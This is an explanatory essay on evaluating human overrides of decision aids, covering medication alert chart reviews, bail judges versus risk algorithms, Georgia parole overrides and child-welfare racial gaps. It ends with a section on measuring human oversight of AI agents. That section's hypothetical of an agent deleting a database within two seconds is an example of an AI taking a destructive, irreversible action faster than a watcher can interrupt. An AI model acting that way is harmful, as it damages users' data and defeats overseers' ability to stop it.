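Two studies led by Karen Nanji used chart review to judge whether prescribers' overrides of medication alerts were appropriate. The first covered 157,483 alerts on about two million outpatient medication orders. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts. Reviewers read the patients' charts for 600 of the overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate, ranging from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. Prescribers had overridden both types almost equally often, so the override rates alone did not reveal this difference.

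| Per 100 outpatient alerts | Allergy | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 77 | 78 |
| Appropriate overrides | 71 | 9 |
| Inappropriate overrides | 6 | 69 |

If we treat each alert as a yes-or-no recommendation and count all mistakes equally, overriding allergy alerts produced 65 more right decisions per 100 alerts than following all of them would have, while overriding kidney alerts produced 59 fewer.

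*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of alerts at Brigham and Women's, a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The figure was 98% for duplicate drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26.4% for alerts based on the patient's age and 2.2% for kidney alerts.

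The allergy and duplicate-drug results show a problem with the alerts, since doctors were nearly always right to reject them. Telling doctors to comply more often would do harm, so the hospital should fix or remove these alerts instead. The kidney results point to poor decisions by prescribers, at least if the reviewers' criteria were sound. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports a higher share of appropriate kidney overrides, 29.4% of the 289 reviewed. In most of the appropriate overrides, the patient's kidney function had only dipped or fluctuated below the drug's cut-off.

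A later review of inpatient kidney alerts found almost the opposite. Between May 2017 and April 2018, prescribers overrode all 37,100 alerts that suggested a different dose and all 5,095 that advised against a drug. Reviewers examined 300 of each. They thought only 12.5% of the dose alerts should have appeared and judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate.

The 90.5% rate of appropriate overrides is weak evidence that the prescribers judged the alerts well. If an override can be inappropriate only when the alert was right to appear, they wrongly rejected 9.5 of the 12.5 valid alerts in every 100, or about three-quarters. Someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would have scored about as well. The share of overrides that are appropriate tends to rise as the alerts get worse, so it can't measure how well prescribers tell good alerts from bad ones. To measure that, reviewers also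 have to examine a sample of the alerts that prescribers accepted.

### How a review works

The choice of which overrides to review can largely decide the result. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in primary care, but its reviewers judged only 496 overrides, eight picked at random from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They found 68.2% appropriate, a figure that describes only heavy overriders. Park and colleagues sampled from 20 alerts that doctors in Seoul frequently overrode, because they expected those alerts to be less relevant. They found only 7.3% clinically relevant, and the share among all alerts at that hospital may well be higher.

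An average across types of override also needs to be weighted by how common each type is. Suppose a hospital has 900 allergy overrides, of which 92% are appropriate, and 100 kidney overrides, of which 12% are. The true average is 84%, but a team that reads 50 of each and doesn't weight the results will get about 52%.

The reviewers then write criteria for each type of alert before they open the charts. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, list their criteria for six intensive care units. They classed an override of an allergy alert as inappropriate if the patient had a documented immune reaction to the drug, had not tolerated it since, and was not being desensitised to it. They classed an override of a kidney alert as inappropriate if the patient's kidneys were impaired and the prescriber had not adjusted the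 dose.

These criteria mainly test whether the alert was right. An "appropriate" override in these studies is therefore closer to a correct override than to a warranted one, because reviewers can judge it appropriate even if the doctor never read the alert.

Ideally, reviewers would see the chart only up to the moment of the order and would not know who the prescriber was or whether she overrode the alert. A study that samples only overrides can't hide her decision from them. The review criteria can also introduce hindsight. For drugs continued from home, Rehr and colleagues classed an override as inappropriate if the chart showed a possible bad reaction to the drug during the hospital stay. The reaction may have come after the override, too late for the doctor to consider it.

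Usually two people judge each case separately and a third settles their disagreements. In Rehr and colleagues' study, a clinical pharmacist and a research assistant agreed 94% of the time, with a physician available when they could not reach consensus. But two reviewers who guessed would also agree fairly often. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (100% − chance agreement)

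Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Rehr and colleagues report 0.87, which is high.

### Where reviewers disagree

*JAMIA*, a HealthExec news report on research in the journal of that name, describes a framework by Allison McCoy of Vanderbilt University and her colleagues. Reviewers judge separately whether an alert should have appeared and whether the doctor responded appropriately. McCoy's team applied the framework to 487 drug alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

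The reviewers thought 391 of the 487 alerts should have appeared. Doctors at first overrode 400 alerts, and the reviewers judged only 82 responses inappropriate. Only 96 alerts should not have appeared, so doctors overrode at least 304 that should have. The reviewers therefore approved of both the alert and the override in at least 222 cases.

Timing explains part of this. Doctors changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. They had accepted only 87 alerts at first, so at least 141 of those changes came after an override, assuming one drug per alert. Perhaps the doctors had checked a new blood test or spoken to a colleague in the meantime. The doctors in Seoul did the opposite, reversing many apparent acceptances within two days.

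The reviewers agreed on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses. Because most alerts and most responses were appropriate, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. If each reviewer approved of about 80% of the alerts, they would agree on 68% by chance, which makes kappa about 0.5. If each approved of 83% of the responses, they would agree on 72% by chance, which makes kappa only about 0.2. They disagreed about roughly 107 responses, more than the 82 they eventually classed as inappropriate. Other reviewers could easily have reached a final figure different from 17% inappropriate.

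The reviewers understandably found the responses harder to judge. Kidney failure is mostly a matter of fact, but whether the doctor should have changed the drug that evening also depends on how much the patient needed it to work and how much risk was acceptable.

Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong, because people with the same professional habits may make the same mistakes. Rehr and colleagues' two reviewers had the same standardised training, and their criteria included their own hospital's guidelines for kidney dosing. If a guideline were out of date, both reviewers might mark down a doctor who had a good reason to depart from it. A hospital could bring in a reviewer from elsewhere, or include a few test cases where later evidence had shown the right answer, though neither would remove habits that the whole profession shares.

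### What doctors' reasons reveal

Many systems ask for a reason when a doctor overrides an alert. Rehr and colleagues examined whether one of the options in their intensive care units, "Inaccurate warning", could help them find faulty alerts. Staff chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Only 22 of the 493 people who overrode an alert ever chose it, and the person who chose it most often did so for fewer than half of their overrides, so staff were probably not clicking it automatically.

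The researchers reviewed the 93 overrides with this reason that concerned doses, allergies or interactions, and judged 66% appropriate. Allergy overrides were appropriate most often, in 40 of 48 cases. In 30 of those, the patient had taken the drug without trouble since the supposed reaction. In another five, the "allergy" was a side effect such as an upset stomach. But staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the same bad alert could interrupt the next doctor. The hospital's previous software had offered to delete a false allergy at the time of the override.

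The reviewers judged none of the 15 interaction overrides appropriate. With so few cases, the true share of appropriate overrides could be as high as 22%. The criteria were also strict, because an override counted as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk of harm, however rare. Most of the interactions could disturb the heart's rhythm, and Rehr and colleagues suggest the doctors may have relied on the close monitoring in intensive care. If so, the doctors agreed with the reviewers about the interaction but not about how small a risk justifies changing a drug.

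Prescribers can also justify an override by promising to do something, without anyone checking whether they do it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers justified 121 of the appropriate overrides by saying that they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed that they did so in only 43. If we count the other 78 as inappropriate, the share of appropriate overrides falls from 68.2% to 52.4%. The decision to override may still have been good in those 78 cases, so how we count them depends on whether we are judging only the decision or also the monitoring that the patient needed.

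Requiring doctors to give a reason for an override doesn't guarantee better data, since a busy doctor can type anything to close the window. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that, in the Saudi data, prescribers gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and 68% of the free-text entries were meaningless characters. Even a careful answer may go unread, because prescribers sometimes give reasons that leave the problem to another person, who Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found often can't see the reason (*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*).

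### Comments that expose faulty alerts

Some doctors use the comment box to complain about the software, and their complaints can be useful. A student researcher noticed this by chance while reading overrides at Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then searched the comments systematically (*Cranky comments*, 2018). Of the 282 rules that had produced an alert in just under two years, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each rule and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

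The researchers found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken, meaning that at least one alert had appeared when it should not have under the rule's own logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart. Together these made up 27% of all active rules. The figure doesn't show how often the faulty rules were wrong, because one misfire was enough for a rule to count as broken. Some of the rules with few comments may be broken too, but the researchers didn't examine them.

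One broken rule warned of low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. Doctors repeatedly replied that the patient's potassium was normal. The alert appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital repaired the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a separate class. One doctor responded to that alert with the comment "you are stupid". A third rule prompted doctors to order blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops.

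The override rate for these rules, taken alone, could have been misread as evidence that doctors were ignoring safety advice. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often an alert drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 expected from a random order. When they ranked them by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested annoyance, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. A statistical classifier that they trained on hand-labelled comments found 17, but it took much more work. Partners now emails all comments daily to the team that maintains the alerts, highlighting those that suggest annoyance.

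### Faults that produce no overrides

Override logs and comments are a poor way to find missing alerts, because nobody can override an alert that never appears. For example, in November 2009, Brigham and Women's changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule for the drug. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued, while new patients got none. The number of alerts fell so gradually that nobody noticed until February 2013, when a researcher tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear.

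Wright and colleagues estimated that about 9,800 amiodarone alerts were missing. They fitted a model to the days when the alert was working, allowing for the long-term trend and weekends, and compared its predictions with the actual counts. They then graphed all 201 active alerts and saw that one for lead screening in two-year-olds had stopped for 850 days. Somebody had apparently edited the wrong rule, adding conditions about sex and smoking that no child could meet. About 177,000 lead-screening alerts never appeared, although many would have been repeats for the same child.

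Users are much better at noticing false alerts. A software upgrade at the same hospital produced about 860,000 extra alerts in a few days, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram, and many users complained immediately. Another fault caused an alert to recommend drugs such as aspirin to heart patients already taking them. That alert appeared 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751. If doctors normally overrode half of the valid alerts and also overrode every false one, their override rate would have jumped from 50% to 87%, even though they treated valid alerts as before.

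The hospital was probably not unusual. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen such a malfunction at their own organisation, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. The sample was small and not representative, but in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues also found 21 suspicious changes in how often 226 rules had fired over five years. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six statistical methods for detecting unusual changes automatically.

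Alert counts don't reveal rules that have been faulty from the start, because the counts for those rules don't change. Comments can reveal them, so a hospital needs both counts and comments. It should also observe how staff work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminds hospital staff to verify a new patient's home medications. It interrupts physicians who open the form before the pharmacists have finished their part. These physicians have good reason to override the reminder even if it is accurate.

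### Reviewing overrides of learned models

Aaron and colleagues could call a rule broken because they could compare each alert with the written logic. A model that learned to predict sepsis from thousands of old records has no such logic. Reviewers may see that its advice was wrong for one patient but be unable to tell whether the model malfunctioned or made an error expected of any imperfect predictor. The hospital can't repair the model by adding carvedilol to a list, and retraining it may change its advice for other patients. Its accuracy can also drift as patients and treatments change, even if nobody edits the model.

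The criteria are also harder to write in advance for a learned model. Reviewers of a kidney alert can look up the recommended dose, but a learned model may propose a treatment in a situation that no guideline covers. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues avoided part of this problem because many physicians faced the same six decisions, so the researchers needed a best treatment only for those. In a hospital, every patient is different and usually only one doctor makes each decision.

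A hospital could adapt that design by giving several physicians the patient's chart as it stood at the moment of the decision, without the AI's advice, and asking what they would do. If most of them independently choose what the overriding doctor chose, her decision was at least normal for her profession. Their agreement is weaker evidence that she was right to override when the model has detected a real pattern that doctors miss, because the whole panel would miss it too.

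## When an override hides its own outcome: bail and parole

Chart reviewers can usually find out what happened to a patient after a doctor overrode an alert, but when a judge overrides a bail algorithm, her decision can prevent anyone from learning whether she was right. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing Ivan, who is awaiting trial for theft, and the judge keeps him in jail. She was right if he would have missed his court date or committed a crime after being released, but nobody can observe what he would have done because he was never released.

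If the algorithm had recommended detention and the judge had released him, the court would soon have learned whether he turned up. Outcomes like these are selective, meaning that people can observe them only after some decisions. Researchers call the resulting difficulty the selective labels problem. Selective outcomes give the judge one-sided feedback, since she learns whom she was wrong to release but never whom she was wrong to detain. They also mislead analysts who use only recorded outcomes.

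### How missing outcomes can flatter a judge

Suppose an algorithm assesses 100 defendants and recommends releasing 80 of them. The judge also releases 80, but she overrides 40 recommendations. She detains 20 people the algorithm would have released and releases the 20 it would have detained. "Misconduct" here means missing court or being arrested for a new crime.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Defendants | Misconduct if released | Outcome on record? |
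|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 60 | 9 | Yes |
| Release | Detain | 20 | 1 | No |
| Detain | Release | 20 | 2 | Yes |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 11 committed misconduct, or 13.8%. If she had followed every recommendation, the figure would have been 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, so her overrides did harm.

An analyst can't see the middle row. He might estimate how the algorithm would have done from the 60 people it recommended releasing and the judge did release. Nine of them, or 15%, committed misconduct. By this estimate, the judge seems to beat the algorithm by more than a point, when she is really more than a point worse. She detained some of the safest defendants, which removed the algorithm's best choices from the record. If she had detained the most dangerous ones instead, the same comparison would have understated how much she improved on the algorithm.

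### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, tries to account for the outcomes that overrides hide. It covers 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

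A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Only the second reason tests her skill at prediction, so the researchers hold the release rate constant. They compare a judge who releases 75% of defendants with an "algorithmic counterfactual" that releases the 75% with the lowest risk scores, whatever the tool actually recommended. This separates a judge's ability to tell who is riskier from her threshold for release, much as signal detection theory does. The comparison assumes that judges try to release the people they consider least likely to commit misconduct, so a judge with another aim will look unskilled.

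The researchers then need judges who see similar defendants. The court runs day and night, and judges rotate through its shifts, so a defendant's judge depends mostly on when and where the police arrested him. Within a shift, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, which economists call quasi-random assignment. The defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges, as they would be if assignment were random. The adjustment for shifts also assumes that a judge who is more lenient than her colleagues on one shift is more lenient on the others.

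When judges see similar defendants, the outcomes of people one judge releases can help us estimate how people another judge detains would have behaved if released. If one judge released everyone the algorithm recommends releasing, every outcome would be on record, and their misconduct rate would be the true average for that group. Other judges see the same mix of people, so the same average would apply to the defendants the algorithm recommends releasing in their cases.

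If no judge releases the whole group, the researchers plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then draw a line through the points and extend it to 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see 15% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 14.4%, the line reaches 13.8% at full release, which is the researchers' actual estimate for people with a release recommendation. Their estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. This method assumes that the trend among the judges continues to 100%.

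The researchers repeat the exercise with different score cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%, then subtract it from each judge's own misconduct rate. Some judges heard only a hundred or so cases, so luck explains part of the difference. The researchers correct for this with a method that estimates the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm, though it can't reliably identify which ones.

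### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

About 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate (95% confidence interval: roughly 78% to 100%). On average, the judges' rate was higher by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. A more sophisticated machine-learning model that used the same inputs would have cut misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points on average, and about 95% of judges did worse than that model.

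The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain, with a confidence interval of about 42% to 97%. The estimate comes from comparing the 15.9% misconduct rate among the people judges released with the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. If both figures are right, the people judges jailed would have committed misconduct less often than the people they released.

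The researchers point out that the city could therefore have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate among those released. But the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to nearly 15 per 100 defendants, because judges had released only 83% of them. Whether universal release would have been better depends on how bad it is to jail 17 people to prevent one or two incidents.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and their results don't seem to be just luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise).

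### What the better judges did differently

The researchers can't identify the 10% individually, so they compare two broader groups. The weaker group contains judges who are at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contains all the other judges. On average, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

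The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts in the algorithm's formula, such as prior arrests and probation. Experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. That result was only just statistically significant, and testing eight characteristics gives about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

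The stronger judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models would have performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges' real decisions were better than their model's, so whatever else they took into account was helping them. They were noticing real exceptions, which Meehl called broken legs. The weaker judges' real decisions were worse than their model's, and they mostly saw exceptions where there were none.

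Weaker judges, for example, were more reluctant than stronger judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people when the written report to the judge listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant cases. After they heard the case of a stranger arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate at its lowest two shifts after the case, down about 12 points. Across all judges, release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, and the extra detentions didn't detectably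 lower misconduct among the people who were still released. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two groups falls just short of statistical significance, so these results are better evidence that judges overreact than that only weak judges do.

Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey. The stronger ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford to pay. Their decisions fit these answers, since they set money bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often.

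That pattern is also a problem for the main result, because the method treats every decision as either release or detention. The stronger judges were 12.8 points more likely to order pretrial supervision, which might stop some people from missing court. If it does, part of the lower misconduct among their defendants came from the conditions of release rather than from better choices about whom to release. The researchers cite evidence that money bail doesn't change misconduct, but that evidence doesn't show whether supervision or drug treatment does.

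### May judges weigh anything else?

A judge who detains a homeless defendant for his own safety will look like a poor predictor, even if she predicted his behaviour perfectly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reply that the law in the city they studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and that judges are explicitly told this. A judge who pursues other aims has therefore still failed at the task the law set her. They concede that she might have failed for reasons other than bad prediction.

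The court's paperwork is less clear than the law. In a sample report from the study, an officer gives three reasons for recommending that the judge override the algorithm, including evidence of mental illness that may make the defendant harmful "to self or others". A judge who reads this could reasonably think she may consider harm to the defendant. The Virginia officer who feared for a heroin user's life thought the same.

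Judges might also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who worries only about violence, for example, could tolerate many missed hearings. The researchers tested this by counting only missed hearings, then only new crimes, then only violent crimes. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they split defendants by race, age, education level and charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in each group. It is therefore unlikely that most judges were sacrificing accuracy to favour one of these groups. These checks can't rule out goals that cut across the groups, and a re-arrest is an imperfect proxy for a crime.

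### How much depends on the extrapolation

The estimate for detained defendants is sensitive to the shape of the line. If judges release 83% of defendants and 15.9% of those commit misconduct, an overall rate of 14.7% implies that about 9% of the detained would have done so. When the researchers let the line curve, the overall estimate fell to 13.5%, which implies only about 2% among the detained. This arithmetic is rough because it ignores the adjustment for shifts, but 2% is hard to believe for people whom judges thought too risky to release. A line that ends too low would make the algorithm look better than it is.

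The researchers have a good reply. Many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often needs to be extended only a short way. In one check, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then considered the best and worst cases for everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the comparison between judges, the same best and worst cases would have allowed any share of judges from 0% to 98%, so most of the method's power comes from quasi-random assignment.

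The line could also mislead if lenient judges were unusually good or bad at choosing whom to release, because its slope would then reflect skill as well as leniency. The researchers found the more skilled judges spread evenly across the range of release rates, which is reassuring, but they used the same extrapolation to decide which judges were more skilled.

Even if every assumption holds, the method scores a judge's decisions as a whole, so we can't use it to determine whether she was right to detain Ivan.

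It is also hard to know how far the result applies to other courts. Judges in this city usually made their decision from the written report, before a video hearing that lasted under five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and defence lawyers offered only perfunctory information. A judge who questions defendants and hears both sides has more chances to learn information the algorithm lacks, but more chances to be misled. The researchers conclude that the right policy on overrides depends on how good the people making them are, and they don't claim that 90% is a universal figure.

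### A trial of showing the recommendation

For a court that already employs judges, a more practical question may be whether giving them a recommendation improves their decisions. A randomised trial can answer this without extrapolating. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. The assessment leads to a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff showed the judge the assessment only when the number was even.

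Randomising which cases come with the assessment lets us measure its effect on needless cash bail despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, 700 of whom would attend court if released. The judge gives a signature bond to 500 of the 700 without the assessment and to 520 with it, so needless cash bail falls from 200 cases to 180. We can't observe the 700, but that number should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract, and the fall is about 20 whatever the number is.

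The trial's early data include 1,891 people's first arrests, about 40% of the cases it enrolled. The counts for missed court dates are:

| | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Signature bonds, then missed court | 218 | 221 |
| Signature bonds, then no missed court | 487 | 484 |

The two columns are almost identical. Cases where the assessment was shown had 0.8 more mistakes per 100, made up of 0.2 more releases that ended in a missed court date and 0.6 more needless cash bail decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) adjusted for differences between defendants and also found no significant change in mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

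They call their estimates relatively precise, but a simple calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases to 8 more. Their adjustments may narrow this interval, but the early data seem too few to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The judge did pay some attention to the assessment. The judge's decision differed from its recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had, which is the override rate. Seeing the assessment therefore reduced disagreements by nearly a fifth, without detectably improving accuracy. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, similarly concludes that these aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright found what looks like a much larger effect in Kentucky, where lenient recommendations increased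 lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This may be because judges there had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate what would have happened if the assessment alone had made the decisions. No defendants had their cases decided that way, so they can only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, the assessment would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a language model they gave the same facts about each defendant.

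This result and the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compare judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues take the assessment's recommendations as they stand. The assessment recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the Dane County judge imposed it in 25%. A stricter rule will usually produce more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants well. The judge could therefore be worse than the assessment at ranking defendants and still make better decisions, because the assessment's threshold is too strict.

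The trial's definition of a mistake also has a limit. Cash bail counts as correct whenever the person would have committed misconduct on a signature bond. But some people pay the bail and still miss court, so the judge's stricter decision didn't prevent the misconduct.

### Harsher supervision in Georgia

Parole officers face a milder version of the problem. Everyone on parole is out of prison, so the authorities can record whether each person is arrested again, but they can't see what that person would have done under a different level of supervision.

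*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state agency that supervised them. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Officers could override it in either direction. To compare similar people, the researchers looked at the 8,352 whose scores were next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9). Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 15% of them and looser supervision for 11%.

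After stricter overrides, 55% of people were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. The difference was between 5.2 and 8.0 percentage points, depending on the statistical adjustments. Looser overrides made no significant difference to re-arrests. If the adjustments are adequate, the most fully adjusted estimate rules out an increase of more than about one point, so looser overrides may have saved officers some effort while doing little harm.

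Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can identify people who benefit from stricter supervision. But stricter supervision might reduce re-arrests for anybody, in which case an officer who picked people at random would get the same result. To credit the officers' judgment, the researchers would need to show that stricter supervision helped the people the officers picked more than it would have helped others with the same score.

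The people officers picked also had different histories to begin with. They had more arrests for violence, fewer for drugs and property crimes, and had spent longer in prison. Assamidanov and Powell acknowledge that overrides weren't random, but argue that officers chose people who were more likely to reoffend, so the true benefit should be larger than the estimate. Their results suggest otherwise. When they also adjusted for criminal history, the estimated benefit shrank from 8.0 points to 6.0, which is what we would expect if these people's records already predicted fewer re-arrests. Officers may have been worried about how serious a new crime would be rather than how likely it was.

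According to the paper, Georgia assigned parole officers at random, which could have solved this problem. If some officers override much more often than others, researchers can compare everyone assigned to the officers who override more with everyone assigned to those who override less, whether or not an override took place. But the main regression compares people by whether they received an override and has no term for the officer, so the paper's results are much weaker evidence about overrides than the bail study's.

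### Overrides and gaps between groups

Overrides can also be judged on fairness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm would have had. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, which is evidence that the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

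The judges' reactions to violent cases suggest one way that overrides can widen the racial gap in release rates. After a judge heard about a stranger's violent arrest, release rates fell by 10.0 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

In child protection, overrides seem to have had the opposite effect. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions about which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20% if workers had always followed the algorithm, but their decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations.

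Some of that reduction could have happened without any insight. Suppose workers reverse a share *r* of recommendations at random, whatever the child's race. Then

new gap = old gap × (1 − 2*r*)

With an override rate of 27.5%, a 20-point gap between two groups would shrink to 9 points even if workers chose at random which recommendations to override. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless the overrides were also accurate. A wider gap is stronger evidence of how a judge decides, because random overrides normally shrink gaps. A judge who widens one is probably treating the groups differently, or reacting to something more common in one of them, such as having no telephone.

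The two studies also measure different gaps. Cheng and colleagues compared overall investigation rates, which anyone can count. A smaller gap in these rates is an improvement if the algorithm overestimated the danger to Black children, but it could also mean that workers missed some real danger. The bail researchers compared people with the same risk of misconduct, which is closer to what most people mean by fairness, but they had to estimate that risk for everyone in jail.

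The settings may explain some of the difference too. Child-protection workers can consider a family's circumstances and past contact with the agency, and many know where the algorithm's data are misleading. The bail judges had only a short report and a hearing of a few minutes, so first impressions could influence them more. The size of the algorithm's initial gap also matters, because people have more opportunity to narrow a large gap than a small one.

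This may be why the court evidence is mixed. In Dane County, following the Public Safety Assessment alone would have imposed needless cash bail on an especially large share of non-white defendants, so the judge's more lenient decisions probably protected many of them. Giving the judge the assessment had little effect on racial gaps, but Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that it widened the gap between men and women, because the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

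## Overriding systems that act on their own

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands on a computer. It usually continues unless somebody stops it, whereas a bail algorithm can't jail anyone until a judge agrees. If a doctor doesn't look at an advisory system, its advice goes unused, but a programmer who doesn't monitor an agent has in effect accepted everything it does. The same is true of a passenger in a self-driving car.

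People can supervise a system that acts on its own by approving each action in advance, by watching and interrupting, or by taking over the task themselves. Each method needs its own version of the override rate.

| Rate | What to count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Actions the person approves | Actions the system submits for approval |
| Interruption rate | Turns the person interrupts | All turns, or hours of the system's work |
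| Takeover rate | Times the person takes control | Hours or miles under the system's control |

A rejected action is an override, so the override rate at approval prompts is 100% minus the approval rate. Suppose an agent attempts 400 actions, 300 of them under standing permissions, and asks about the other 100. If the user approves 97, the approval rate is 97%, but the user had a chance to check only a quarter of the actions.

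A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Turns are easy to count but vary widely in length. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports a median of about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. A long turn gives the user more time to find a reason to interrupt, so an analyst should also calculate interruptions per hour.

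The rates of rejection and interruption also depend on each other. A programmer who switches from approving each command to watching the system work will reject less and interrupt more, even if she objects to the same actions as before.

### Correct overrides that come too late

An approval prompt holds the action back until the person answers, so a rejection always comes in time to prevent it, but an interruption may come too late. If an error becomes visible at time *v* and the harm becomes irreversible at time *h*, the person has *h* − *v* to notice the error, decide what to do and stop the system. If an agent deletes a database two seconds after the command appears, hardly anyone watching could react in time. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second, so it travels 58 metres before a driver who takes two seconds to react does anything.

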